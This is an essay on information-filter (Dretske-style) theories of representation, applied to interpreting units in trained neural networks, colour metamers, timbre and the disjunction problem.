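# Information-Filter Accounts of Representation and What Inspecting Learned Models Reveals

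## Information, properties and the insides of a trained model

Information-filter accounts of representation are a family of views in the philosophy of mind about how a physical state comes to stand for something beyond itself. On these views, a system samples the world, keeps some of the differences between its samples and loses the rest, and its output represents a property by carrying information about it. The output is less detailed than the samples. For example, a colour filter may separate red from green while treating scarlet and crimson alike. These views bear on artificial neural networks because researchers can now inspect a trained network, find internal states that correlate with dogs, curves or cities, and ask what those states represent.

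Suppose a unit inside an image-recognition network is active whenever a photograph contains a dog. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a similar unit in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories and has to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog. That unit is active for dog heads at any angle. The unit in our example might represent dogs, dog-like fur, which nearly every photographed dog has, or only a certain pattern of pixels. Its activity on ordinary photographs fits all three possibilities, because the dog, the fur and the pixels appear together.

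Unusual photographs would help decide whether the unit represents dogs or fur. If it stays inactive for a hairless dog and becomes active for a fur rug, that is evidence for fur. But no photograph can count against the answer that it represents pixels, because whatever activates the unit does so through the pixels. Accepting or rejecting that answer takes a theory of what representing is, as well as more experiments.

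### Layers, weights, activations and training

A neural network performs a long series of simple calculations, using units arranged in layers. The first layer takes in input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. Each later layer takes in the previous layer's numbers, and the last layer gives the answer. Every connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the earlier unit affects the later one. A positive weight raises the later unit's total, and a negative weight lowers it.

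In InceptionV1 a unit multiplies each incoming number by its weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

If the incoming numbers are 0.5 and 2, the weights are 4 and −0.5, and the constant b is zero, the total is 2 − 1, so the activation is 1. Activations change with each photograph, while the weights stay fixed. An "active" unit is one whose activation is well above zero.

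Training sets a network's weights. A program runs the network on an example whose correct answer is known, scores how wrong the output is, adjusts the weights slightly to lower that score, and repeats this with the next example. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) give the example of an imaginary credit-scoring network called SmartCredit. It has ten layers of 128 units, which gives 9 × 128 × 128 connections, or roughly 150,000. Lucie, a customer with a score of 550, points to one unit in the middle whose output is 13,483 and asks what that number means. The bank answers that it means nothing by itself, and that the same program, trained on other cases, could have ended up judging people's political affiliation.

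The dog unit suggests that the bank gave up too early. Olah and colleagues traced weights back through several layers and found two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and later units respond to heads facing either way. A network that responded only to furry texture would not need this arrangement, so the wiring is evidence that the unit does more than detect fur. A list of photographs could not provide that kind of evidence. The wiring leaves open whether the unit represents the animal or only how the animal looks in a picture.

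### Vehicle, content and the two senses of "feature"

Philosophers call the thing that does the representing the vehicle and the thing it represents the content. On a road map, a blue line is the vehicle and the river it stands for is the content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to networks, where the vehicle is an internal state whose function is to encode something, and the content is the outside condition it encodes. In the dog case, everyone agrees that the vehicle is the unit's activation, but there is a dispute over the content.

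A vehicle in a network may be a pattern across many units, and one unit may be part of several vehicles. Olah and colleagues found a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They also found a car-detecting unit whose output the next layer spreads over several units that mainly respond to dogs.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain networks by their internal workings, often uses the word "feature" for both vehicle and content. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples. *Zoom In* describes features as "connected by weights", which places them inside the network, but also describes units that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which places them in the photograph. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly use the word for properties in the picture, such as the colour red or a dog snout, but sometimes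 call a curve detector a feature. A more recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), places features inside the network. It defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of a network's possible activations, whose activation predicts the presence of some concept and causally affects that concept's expression.

This double use causes some confusion. "The network has a dog feature" may mean that some state inside the network correlates with the presence of dogs, which experiments can show, or that the state is about dogs, which is in dispute. A researcher who establishes the weaker claim can seem to have established the stronger one. Barez and colleagues warn of a related danger, that a label such as "borzoi detector" may reflect the choice of the person who applied it.

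### Determinable and determinate

A determinable is a general property that things can have in more specific ways, called its determinates. Colour is a determinable, and red is one of its determinates. The terms are relative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* explains. Anything red is some particular shade of red, such as scarlet, so red is also a determinable. W. E. Johnson introduced this use of the words in 1921. Stephen Yablo later made part of the idea exact by proposing that P is a determinate of Q only if anything with P must have Q, while something could have Q without P. For example, anything scarlet must be red, but something can be red without being scarlet.

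That condition is not enough, since "red and round" also guarantees "red". Scarlet differs because it is not red plus some separate ingredient. Determinates of the same determinable also exclude each other at the same level, so a surface cannot be both red all over and blue all over. Red and round are therefore not determinates of "red or round", since a ball can be both. Johnson assumed that things are always perfectly determinate, however loosely people describe them. This is still disputed, but even if he was right, a representation can be less specific than the thing it represents. For example, it may present a wall as red without specifying the shade.

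The curve detectors in InceptionV1 fit this pattern well. They come in families, and each member responds to curves near one orientation. As a curve rotates away from that orientation, the member's activity gradually falls and its neighbour's rises. Orientation is the determinable, and each member's activity corresponds to a range of orientations, which is a coarser determinate than an exact angle.

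The dog unit raises a harder problem. When we ask whether a state represents red or scarlet, we are asking how finely it represents. Being a dog, having dog-like fur and producing certain pixels are different properties, not more and less specific versions of one, so here we are asking which property the unit represents. We could answer the first question without being able to answer the second.

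### Entropy and mutual information

If representation rests on information, it seems natural to measure how much information the unit carries about each candidate and pick the highest. Information theory supplies the measure. The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the values X can take, and logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another:

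I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known.

Suppose a collection of 100 photographs contains 50 with dogs. Let D have the value "dog" or "no dog". Each value has probability one half, so H(D) is exactly 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin. Now suppose the unit is active for all 50 dogs and also for 10 photographs of fur rugs and coats. When it is inactive there is never a dog, and no uncertainty remains. When it is active there is a dog in 50 cases out of 60, which leaves 0.65 bits. Activity occurs in 60 photographs of the 100, so the remaining uncertainty averages 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits, and the unit's state carries 1 − 0.39 = 0.61 bits about dogs. (On the philosopher Fred Dretske's stricter definition, which demands certainty, the active unit would not carry the information that there is a dog at all.)

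Fur scores higher. If the same 60 photographs are the ones that show dog-like fur, the unit's state removes all 0.97 bits of uncertainty about fur. But the pixels score just as high. They completely determine the unit's activation, so they share 0.97 bits with the unit's state, which is the state's entire entropy and the most it can share with anything. No property of the world, including fur and dogs, can score higher than the pixels, so picking the highest score never gives a reason to prefer a property of the world to a property of the picture.

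Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make the corresponding point about brains. A dog reflects light, which forms an image on the retina, which in turn causes a brain state. That state correlates with the dog, the light and the image, so correlation does not determine which of them it represents. Following the philosopher Jerry Fodor, they add that a horse in poor light may cause the same state, so a theory must also allow for error. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) observes that work with probes, small models trained to predict a property from activations, sometimes blurs the line between two candidates for what is represented, the "world" and the "data".

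The amount of information a state carries about dogs also depends partly on what else the system encounters. Removing the ten rugs and coats from the collection raises the unit's information about dogs from 0.61 to 0.99 bits, equal to its information about fur and pixels, without changing any weights.

### Externalism

Content externalism holds that the content of at least some states depends partly on the system's surroundings or history, even though the states themselves may be entirely inside the system. Donald Davidson illustrated the idea with sunburn. Sunburn is a condition of the skin, but skin damage is sunburn only if the sun caused it, even if a scald looks the same under a microscope. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* defines internalism as the opposing view that content depends only on properties of our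 bodies, such as our brains.

The best-known argument for externalism is Hilary Putnam's from 1975, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* retells. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is some substance other than H₂O. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a person on Earth and an exact duplicate on the other planet both say "water is wet". They are alike inside, yet each is talking about the liquid on their own planet. Tyler Burge reached a similar conclusion in 1979 by varying the community instead of the liquid. A man wrongly believes he has arthritis in his thigh, because doctors use "arthritis" only for the joints. If the doctors around him had used the word more widely, the same man, unchanged inside, would have had a different and true belief.

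The same argument applies to the dog unit. Suppose another planet has animals that look exactly like dogs but share no ancestry with them, and engineers there train a network identical to ours, in the same way, on photographs that match ours pixel for pixel. The two networks would have the same weights and activations. Anyone who accepts Putnam's conclusion about water should say that the unit in their network represents their animals, not dogs, but inspecting the two networks could not reveal this difference.

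Tim Crane rejected this verdict, arguing that Burge's patient has the same dispositions in both communities and therefore the same concept. Robert Cummins objected that finding out about the nature of belief takes empirical research. His objection has some force here, since few people have firm intuitions about what an activation means. Others accept the thought experiments but add a second, "narrow" kind of content that duplicates share. For the twin dog units, this might be something like the look of a dog.

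Cappelen and Dever side firmly with the externalists. They argue that looking for content in a network's computations is like studying the threads of a dollar bill to find out why it is worth a dollar. The comparison works well for explaining why the credit network's output is a credit score at all, but less well for single units. All the units in InceptionV1 were trained on the same photographs, so the photographs alone cannot explain why one unit would be about dogs and another about cars. The connections must be part of the explanation, and Cappelen and Dever do allow that internal states may play a role.

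### What divides the positions

The views that follow from this differ on two questions. The first is what makes a state about one property and not another. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the usual answers into information principles, based on what a state correlates with under the relevant conditions, and use principles, based on what the state causes. Under information principles, a unit that is active for cats is a candidate for representing cats. Under use principles, it would matter whether turning the unit up makes the system talk about cats or seek them out. Chalmers reports a widespread belief that neither kind of principle is enough alone.

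The second question is how much of the answer anyone can find by looking inside the model. Chalmers describes the task as working from the computational facts about a system, "plus relevant environmental facts", to what it represents. The more environmental facts are relevant, the less inspection alone can settle. Even a complete command of the insides might leave the content unknown. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes a state that researchers can detect, locate, measure and alter with predictable effects, without being able to say in human concepts what distinction it encodes. That is a gap in their understanding of the network if content depends only on the insides, but if content also depends on history, part of what they lack may be in the training photographs.

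## The filter view: an output tells which range of a property was sampled

The filter view is an information principle in Chalmers's sense, since it determines what a state represents by what the state correlates with. On this view, a state represents the whole range of conditions that would have produced it, and nothing narrower. Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, gives the example of a speedometer that registers a car's speed in whole miles per hour, from 0 to 99, and sends it to a converter that plays one of four tones. Each tone covers a range of speeds that roughly matches one of the four gears, so a novice driver can hear when to change gear.

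| Tone | Speeds (mph) | Chance of hearing it | Bits it carries about the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0–14 | 0.15 | 2.74 |
| Second | 15–24 | 0.10 | 3.32 |
| Third | 25–49 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Highest | 50–99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If all 100 speeds are equally likely, the speedometer carries about 6.6 bits of information about the speed, while the tones carry 1.74 bits on average. The third tone plays at both 32 and 43 mph. A driver who hears it can tell that the car is going between 25 and 49 mph, but not its exact speed.

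"Filter account" is a label for a family of views held by writers who do not form a school. Dretske supplies most of the theory, and philosophers of colour have argued over the best-developed example. The philosopher John Kulvicki's account of recording is closely related. As Wilson reports in a discussion of photography, Kulvicki holds that recording is "witless", meaning that it needs no intelligence while it runs, and that it must allow playback, which reproduces the recorded pattern. The recorded content is whatever pattern a recording of the playback would also record. Suppose someone photographs a red door on black-and-white film and then photographs the print. The recorded content includes the pattern of light and dark, which the second photograph preserves, but not the redness, which the first photograph lost.

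Kulvicki distinguishes recordings from representations. A speed camera may record a driver without anybody using the picture to represent that driver. A filter account of representation goes further by treating the information an output carries as its content.

### Cells

The view is easy to state exactly. Let X be the set of possible inputs and Y the set of outputs. A filter is a function f that gives each input x a single output f(x), and gives some different inputs the same output. The cell of an output y is the set of all inputs that produce it:

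C(y) = {x in X : f(x) = y}

Every input in X lies in exactly one cell, just as every number from 0 to 99 lies in exactly one of the four speed ranges. On the filter account, output y carries the information that the input lies in C(y).

Someone has to choose X before this definition can be applied. For the third tone, X could be the set of speeds, the set of positions of the speedometer's pointer, or the set of rates at which the axle can turn. Each choice gives the same tone a different cell. Once we choose speed, the definition determines how finely the tone represents speed, but it does not explain why the tone should represent speed rather than the pointer's position. The dog unit in InceptionV1 raised the same problem, and the filter account does not solve it.

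### Dretske's condition

Dretske's definition of information explains why the content should be the cell and not some smaller or larger range. In the version that Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives, a signal r carries the information that a thing s has property F when two conditions hold:

P(s is F | r, k) = 1

P(s is F | k) < 1

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities at s. To carry the information that s is F, the signal must make this certain when k alone does not. If a receiver knows only that the speed is between 0 and 99 mph, the third tone raises the probability of "25 to 49 mph" from 0.25 to 1, so it carries the information that the speed is in that range. It raises the probability of "43 mph" only from 0.01 to 0.04, so it does not carry the information that the speed is 43 mph.

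The tone also carries the information that the speed is between 10 and 60, because the tone makes that certain too. Dretske accepts this result, and holds that a signal carrying the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, that it is not a circle, and that it is a circle or a square. Under this definition, each signal therefore carries many pieces of information, and identifying the cell takes a further step.

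Dretske distinguishes between carrying information in digital form and in analog form. A signal carries the information that s is F in digital form if it carries no more specific information about s, and in analog form if it does. These senses of the words have little to do with discrete and continuous quantities. The spoken sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries that information in digital form because it tells us nothing more specific about the cup. A photograph of the cup carries the same information in analog form because it also shows roughly how much coffee there is and what shape the cup has.

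A filter's output carries the cell in digital form, because any larger set is less specific and any smaller set leaves out some input that would have produced the same output. If that input had any chance of occurring, the probability that the actual input falls in the smaller set is below 1. For the third tone, the narrowest range certain to contain the speed is 25 to 49 mph.

Dretske regards the loss of detail as an achievement. A program that stores an exact template of one letter A, and responds only to a perfect match, has merely relabelled its input. To recognise the letter, a program must respond in the same way to As of different sizes, typefaces and orientations, and so discard those differences. Learning works similarly. A child with sharp eyes may receive more information from a daffodil than a short-sighted teacher does, but only the teacher can identify the flower. To learn to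 identify it, the child needs a different way of sorting the information they already receive.

Dretske gives three reasons for this strict demand for certainty. First, if a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, each with probability 0.91, without carrying the information that s is both, since the probability of both might be as low as 0.82. Second, information should survive copying. If A is 0.91 probable given B, and B is 0.91 probable given C, then A may be less than 0.9 probable given C, so information could be lost along a chain even though every link met the threshold. Third, any lower threshold would be arbitrary. Knowing that a ball came from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones isn't enough to know that it is red.

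One objection is that real signals never achieve certainty, since the speedometer's spring might break. Dretske replies that we measure information against background conditions that we treat as fixed, which he calls channel conditions. Just as we call a room empty despite its dust and air molecules, we judge a gauge without considering that a prankster might have tampered with it. He concedes that the choice of background is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. This is a bigger concession for a theory of content than for a theory of gauges, because adding or removing a possibility can change which inputs belong to a cell.

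Information in Dretske's sense cannot be false, but a representation should be able to be wrong. If a short circuit sets off the third tone at 60 mph, the tone does not carry the information that the speed is between 25 and 49 mph. Dretske later used a theory of function to account for error.

The other limit is that carrying information may not be enough for representation. Dretske himself says that the tone device neither sees nor knows anything. Matthen argues in *Visual Concepts* that the visual system classifies objects because it manipulates information that differentiates them and serves the organism's efforts to gain knowledge, not merely because its states carry that information. If so, the filter account explains what an output represents when it does represent something, but does not establish which outputs do.

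### Two sensors and three cones

Colour shows how a filter can merge inputs that are physically quite different. Imagine light with only four bands of wavelength, so that four numbers describe its spectrum, one for the strength of each band. One sensor adds up bands 1 and 2, and a second sensor adds up bands 3 and 4:

f(a, b, c, d) = (a + b, c + d)

The spectra (3, 1, 2, 2) and (1, 3, 4, 0) both give the output (4, 4), although the second light is twice as strong in band 3 and has nothing in band 4. The cell of (4, 4) contains every spectrum whose first two numbers add up to 4 and whose last two do too. If each band can take whole-number strengths from 0 to 4, there are 625 possible spectra, and 25 of them are in this cell. If all 625 are equally likely, the output provides log₂(625/25) = 4.64 of the 9.29 bits needed to identify the spectrum. The missing bits specify how each total divides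 between its two bands, and no later stage that receives only (4, 4) can recover them.

Human daylight vision does much the same with three kinds of sensor. These are the cones, light-sensitive cells in the retina, and Hatfield (1992), in *Color Perception and Neural Encoding*, gives their peak sensitivities as 440, 535 and 570 nanometres. Each type also absorbs light well away from its peak, and the ranges overlap. What a cone signals depends on the total it absorbs:

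R = Σ S(λ) E(λ)

In this formula, E(λ) is the strength of the light at wavelength λ, S(λ) is the cone's sensitivity at that wavelength, and the sum runs over all visible wavelengths. A dim light near the cone's peak sensitivity can produce the same total as a brighter light further from it, so one cone's response isn't enough to tell wavelength from brightness. Comparing three types of cone helps, but an entire spectrum is still reduced to three totals. Lights with different spectra but the same three totals look the same, and are called metamers. Screens depend on this. A phone can display yellow by mixing red and green light, without any source of pure yellow.

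Surfaces can also be metamers. Hatfield shows the curves of two materials that look the same green in daylight but reflect very different patterns of wavelengths. Such a match depends on the lighting. In the four-band example, suppose that the spectra (3, 1, 2, 2) and (1, 3, 4, 0) come from two surfaces under a white lamp with strength 4 in every band. The first surface then reflects three quarters of the light in band 1, and the second only one quarter. If the lamp's strength changes to 8 in band 1 and 0 in band 2, with the other bands unchanged, the sensor outputs become (6, 4) and (2, 4), so the sensors can tell the surfaces apart. If X is the set of surfaces, the cells therefore depend on the lamp as well as the sensors.

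### The same output in different surroundings

A filter on numbers shows this dependence more clearly. Let the input x be a whole number from 0 to 15, with all sixteen equally likely, and let the output be x mod 8, the remainder when x is divided by 8. The input has 4 bits of entropy, and the output carries 3 of them because the eight remainders are equally likely. Output 3 occurs when x is 3 or 11, so it carries the information that x is one of those two numbers, but not that x is 3, which has a probability of only 0.5 given the output.

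If the same filter is moved to a place where only the numbers 0 to 7 can occur, output 3 guarantees that x is 3. In a place where only the numbers 8 to 15 can occur, output 3 guarantees that x is 11. If the eight numbers in each place are equally likely, the output carries 3 bits in both, so measuring the amount of information would not reveal that its content had changed, and neither would taking the filter apart.

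This is a form of externalism. Cummins objected that stories like Putnam's about water rely on intuitions about belief. The result here avoids that objection because it follows from Dretske's definition and some arithmetic. An internalist can still accept the arithmetic and deny that an output's content is the information it carries.

The internalist could also reply that in all three places, output 3 goes with a number that leaves a remainder of 3, and that this could be the output's narrow content, the kind that duplicates share. This is reasonable, but it gives the output very little content. The same filter could take its number from a thermometer or a set of scales, so the remainder alone does not settle whether the output concerns temperature or weight.

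Dretske's definition also puts some limits on the externalist result, one of which comes from k, the receiver's prior knowledge. In his chess example, a player knows that other pieces occupy all but two of the squares the opponent's knight could have reached. For that player, a signal that the knight is not on one of the two squares carries the information that it is on the other. Similarly, output 3 carries the information that x is 3 for a receiver who already knows that x is below 8. Some of the difference between surroundings may therefore be a difference in what the receiver knows.

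The other limit is that a perfect record is not enough. Suppose that numbers above 7 could occur but by luck never have. Dretske would say that output 3 still carries only the information that x is 3 or 11, because he requires the signal to depend lawfully on the condition. He imagines a place where all spheres happen to be plastic. A brain state there can carry the information that something is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic. But if a mechanical stop prevents the input from going past 7, output 3 does carry the information that x is 3.

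Many real regularities fall between a mechanical stop and luck. A factory may have used the same plastic for its toy balls for decades, though it could switch tomorrow. It is unclear how Dretske's definition applies to such cases, and a list of past inputs cannot settle the question, because the list would be the same whether a law or luck produced it.

### Coarser determinate or mere disjunction

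"3 or 11" seems a stranger thing to represent than "25 to 49 mph". The speed range is a coarser determinate of speed, in the way that red is a coarser determinate of colour than scarlet, while "3 or 11" looks like a list of two unrelated items. The definition of a filter allows such lists, so the account needs another way to distinguish lists from ranges if outputs are to represent coarser versions of the property sampled.

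The test that ruled out "red or round" does not help here, because x cannot be both 3 and 11. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that determinates at the same level are similar to each other, whereas the parts of a disjunction may not be. Whether 3 and 11 pass this second test depends on how much similarity we require. They are both whole numbers, as red and blue are both colours, but if that were similar enough, any collection of numbers would count as a coarser determinate, and the distinction would be useless.

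A stricter test is whether the cell has gaps, that is, whether it leaves out anything between its members. The range from 25 to 49 mph passes, but "3 or 11" fails because it leaves out 4 to 10. Where only the numbers 0 to 7 can occur, the cell of output 3 contains a single number and passes, so the surroundings can also affect whether an output represents a range or a list.

Metamers do better on this test than their physical variety might suggest, because the lights in a cell form one connected region. The spectrum halfway between (3, 1, 2, 2) and (1, 3, 4, 0) is (2, 2, 3, 1), which also gives (4, 4). Any mixture of two spectra from one cell gives the same readings as they do, because the sensors only add. The cone formula also only adds, so one could fade a light gradually into any of its metamers without changing the three totals.

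The gap test depends on an ordering, though, and there may be more than one. Middle C is about 262 hertz, and the next C up is about 523. A filter that outputs only a note's name puts these two in the same cell and leaves out everything between them, just as x mod 8 does with 3 and 11. On a frequency scale, that cell is full of gaps. But many listeners hear notes an octave apart as very similar, and if we arrange the notes in a circle, like the hours on a clock, all the Cs fall at the same point.

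So anyone who claims that a cell is a genuine coarser determinate has to explain what makes its members neighbours. The ordering might come from physics or from the perceiver. Philosophers who study colour disagree over much the same choice.

### Types of reflectance, or products of our coding

A surface's spectral reflectance is the proportion of light it reflects at each wavelength. *Prospects for timbre physicalism* (Isaac, 2018) explains that Alex Byrne and David Hilbert identify colours with types of reflectance. In filter terms, a colour is a class within the set of all possible reflectances, and a surface belongs to its class even in the dark with nobody looking. A narrow shade is a small class, and red is a larger one that includes many shades.

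Isaac treats this as the model for identifying a perceived quality with something physical, because it meets two requirements. First, the set of reflectances covers every possible surface colour. Second, the set is scientifically respectable, with uses unrelated to human vision. Scientists measure reflectance to work out what meteorites are made of and how much chlorophyll plants contain. The classes that match our colours need not have any such use. Isaac allows them to be disjunctive, provided physics can precisely define the set their members come from.

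That condition is weaker than the gap test. "3 or 11" would meet it, since whole numbers are well defined. Isaac's requirements may show that a colour is a legitimate physical property, but not that it is a coarser determinate of reflectance.

In 1988, C. L. Hardin concluded, much more sceptically, that physical objects are not coloured. Any theory of colour has to explain facts such as orange being more similar to red than to blue. Hardin argued that the physical properties that correlate with colours are not similar to one another in the same ways, and he traced the relations between hues to the way the visual system codes light. On his view, an output that presents a wall as orange reflects that coding rather than a colour the wall has.

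Hardin's objection identifies something the filter account does not explain. The function f sorts spectra into cells, but it does not make any cell more similar to one neighbour than to another. Byrne and Hilbert can say that orange surfaces all have reflectances in a certain class, but the class alone does not explain why orange looks closer to red than to blue. Isaac notes that Paul Churchland has tried to derive the similarities from reflectance. If that attempt succeeded, physics would supply the ordering required for the gap test.

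The further conclusion that nothing is orange is less convincing. Speeds from 25 to 49 mph are a real range, even though its limits matter only because of how a gearbox is designed. A class of reflectances could be real in the same way, even if we have reason to single it out only because of how our eyes work.

Hatfield takes a position between these two. He defines a surface colour as a group of reflectances, often physically disjunctive, that look the same to a certain kind of visual system under its usual natural light. Colour is then a relation between surfaces and perceivers, and he compares it to being a nutrient. Whether a leaf is nutritious depends on who eats it, but this does not make nutrition an illusion. He contrasts his view with Hilbert's earlier one, from 1987, which identified each colour with an individual reflectance, so that two metamers are different colours that look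 alike and the visual output covers many colours. Hatfield counts the metamers as one colour. The cell is the same on both views, which differ over whether "green" names the cell or its members.

### Whether metamers mean lost information

The vision scientist Horace Barlow thought the task of colour vision was to distinguish different distributions of energy over the spectrum. By that standard, colour vision fails with every pair of metamers, which are different spectra that look the same. Hatfield argues that Barlow identified the wrong task, one that would suit a video engineer better than an animal. He suggests that colour vision helps animals tell apart the surfaces they encounter.

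Suppose an animal needs to distinguish healthy plants from soil and rocks. Hatfield points out that two kinds of metamer would do it no harm. A non-plant material could match the green of leaves exactly without causing confusion, as long as it didn't exist in the animal's environment. Different soils and rocks could also match each other, which might even help the animal by removing differences that are irrelevant to finding plants.

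The filter account can separate these two cases more sharply than Hatfield does. The missing leaf-green material is like the missing numbers from 8 to 15. If it never occurs, merging it with leaves loses no information, even about the spectrum. The matching soils do occur, so the animal's eye loses information about which spectrum is present, but none about whether the surface is a plant. Hatfield concludes that metamers need not involve a loss of "(pertinent) information". The qualifier matters because the (4, 4) output discards about half of the information about the spectrum, which could be a serious loss or no loss, depending on what information the system needs.

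Limited evidence supports Hatfield's view of what colour vision is for. In a 1975 study, McFarland and Munz concluded that certain tropical fish evolved two types of cone to improve the contrast between objects and the nearly single-coloured light underwater. Work on the habitat of one South American primate suggested that its main task was to distinguish shades of green from each other and from contrasting colours. But Gerald Jacobs, whose comparative survey Hatfield relies on, admitted that there was still no firm evidence that each species' colour vision evolved to suit the spectra it needed to tell apart.

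The spacing of the human cones' sensitivity peaks is also inconclusive. Evenly spaced peaks would sample the spectrum best, but two of the three human peaks are only 35 nanometres apart. Barlow suggested that this similarity lets the eye pool those two cone types to see finer spatial detail. Timothy Goldsmith suggested that genetic constraints left few alternatives.

Hatfield also disagrees with Dretske about what sort of regularity matters. He says that the senses rely on local regularities, which are not laws of physics and may hold only on Earth or only in one species' habitat. Dretske would agree that a green signal carries the information that a plant is present only if the absence of leaf-green rocks was more than luck. He could perhaps count that absence among the channel conditions, but this would make those conditions more arbitrary.

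Hatfield would not accept that a sensation of green represents plants, even if the connection between them were perfectly reliable. He considers a place where only ripe fruit is red, and denies that perceiving red there means perceiving ripe fruit, unless the system specialises in detecting fruit. He argues that early vision represents surfaces and that later processes recognise fruit. This is a sensible answer to the question of whether the content is fruit or redness, but it rests on a claim about what early vision is for. The correlations can't settle the question, because they would be equally good for both.

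### Timbre as a test outside vision

We can check whether these arguments depend on something special about colour by applying them to hearing. Timbre is what distinguishes two sounds that have the same pitch, loudness and duration, such as the same note played on a flute and on a violin. Isaac asks whether timbre could be a physical property in the way that Byrne and Hilbert say colour is. Candidates for the property we sample include the sound wave that reaches the ear and the event that produced the wave, such as a bow moving across a string.

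Waves meet both of Isaac's requirements. Fourier's theorem shows that a steady complex wave is a sum of sine waves, each with its own frequency, amplitude and phase. Describing how each component grows and fades extends this to sounds that change over time. The resulting set is well defined, useful in other sciences, and large enough to cover every timbre. But a violin in the same room, one down the hall and one outside the window send quite different waves to the ear, and although all three sound like a violin, nobody has identified what their waves share.

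The bow and string are doing the same thing in all three places, but this shared event may not fully explain the constancy. Isaac points out that very different events can sound alike. A crying baby, a muted trumpet and an electric guitar played through a wah pedal have similar timbres, and a brook can sound like a room full of people talking. He calls such cases "timbre metamers". Conversely, a slight change in the angle of a piece of chalk can turn a gentle scratch into a screech.

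Events also do not easily meet both of Isaac's requirements. Mechanical vibrations are a well-defined category, but he argues that they do not cover every timbre. If we add whatever else is needed to cover them all, the category is no longer scientifically well defined, partly because a sound source interacts with the air around it and there is no sharp scientific boundary between the event and the wave.

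In filter terms, how orderly the cells look depends on the choice of X, even though the auditory system stays the same. If X is the set of events, one timbre may correspond to a baby, a trumpet and a guitar, an even more miscellaneous set than "3 or 11". If X is the set of waves, the same timbre might correspond to a connected region, but no one can yet describe that region well enough to tell whether it is connected.

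However, Isaac's metamers are looser than colour metamers, which weakens the comparison. Observers cannot tell two colour metamers apart, but most people can tell the sound of a baby from that of a trumpet. Similarity also fails to sort sounds into cells. A filter must put every input in exactly one cell, but a first sound may be similar to a second, and the second to a third, without the first being similar to the third.

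The bare filter account lacks an ordering, and similarity judgments are better evidence about that. In a 1977 experiment that Isaac describes, John Grey recorded 16 instrumental sounds and equalised their pitch, loudness and duration. Twenty listeners rated how similar each pair was on a 30-point scale, and Grey used the ratings to place the sounds in a three-dimensional space. The flute and the violin were closer to each other than the flute was to the other wind instruments or the violin to the other strings. One dimension probably corresponds to brightness, but the other two have no obvious interpretation. The result counts against ordering timbres by type of instrument, but the experiment was too small and too confined to music to establish the right ordering for timbre in general.

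Isaac suggests a more modest realism, following the psychologist J. J. Gibson, who held that we hear kinds of event that mattered to our ancestors, such as a twig snapping or a tiger growling. The content of a sound would then depend on which events occur around the listener. For example, film studios sometimes use crumpled cellophane to imitate the sound of a fire. A certain crackle may guarantee that something is burning in a forest with no cellophane, but in a studio the same crackle gives the same listener only the information that there is either a fire or some cellophane.

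## The problem of error, and views that add function or use

An animal might have a horse detector, a brain state that becomes active when the animal sees a horse. If the detector also becomes active when the animal sees a cow in the dark, most people would say that the animal has mistaken the cow for a horse. On a pure filter account there is no mistake, because the cell of inputs that activate the detector includes cows in the dark as well as horses. The output therefore means "horse or cow in the dark", which is true of the cow.

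Dretske's strict definition of information leads to the same result. Suppose the animal sees 50 horses and 50 cows, and the detector is active for all the horses and for the ten cows seen in the dark. When the detector is active, there is some chance that a cow is present, so its activity carries only the information that there is either a horse or a cow in the dark. A filter theorist could treat a short circuit as a breakdown of the filter, but this detector is working as it always does at night.

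### The disjunction problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the disjunction problem, because a disjunction joins alternatives with "or". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the problem's best-known form to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor. "Horse or cow in the dark" fits everything that activates the detector, so a theory needs a principled reason for saying that the detector means "horse" and is wrong when a cow activates it.

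Banning disjunctive contents would not help, because some states have them. Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* quotes a 1987 passage in which Fodor says that a theory must allow both for a symbol that means "A or B" and for one that means "A" but sometimes occurs falsely because of a B. Metamers seem to be an example of the first kind, since nobody is mistaken in seeing either of two matching surfaces as green. The horse detector also merges different inputs, but one of them seems to be an error. The definition of a cell does not distinguish between these two cases.

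In 1977 Dennis Stampe suggested an early remedy, which was to count only what activates a state under normal conditions. In daylight only horses activate the detector, so it means "horse". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two of Fodor's objections. First, the detector's behaviour in daylight fits "horse in good light" as well as "horse". Second, even if the detector means "horse" by day, the theory has to explain why it keeps that meaning at night, when other things activate it. It is also unclear what makes conditions normal, since darkness is normal for an animal that feeds at night.

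### The distance problem

The detector's output correlates with the light and the retinal image as well as with the horse. As with the dog unit and its pixels, we need a reason to say that the output is about the animal. What the output is about also affects whether it is an error. A cow in the dark produces the kind of retinal image that activates the detector, so the output would be correct if it were about the image.

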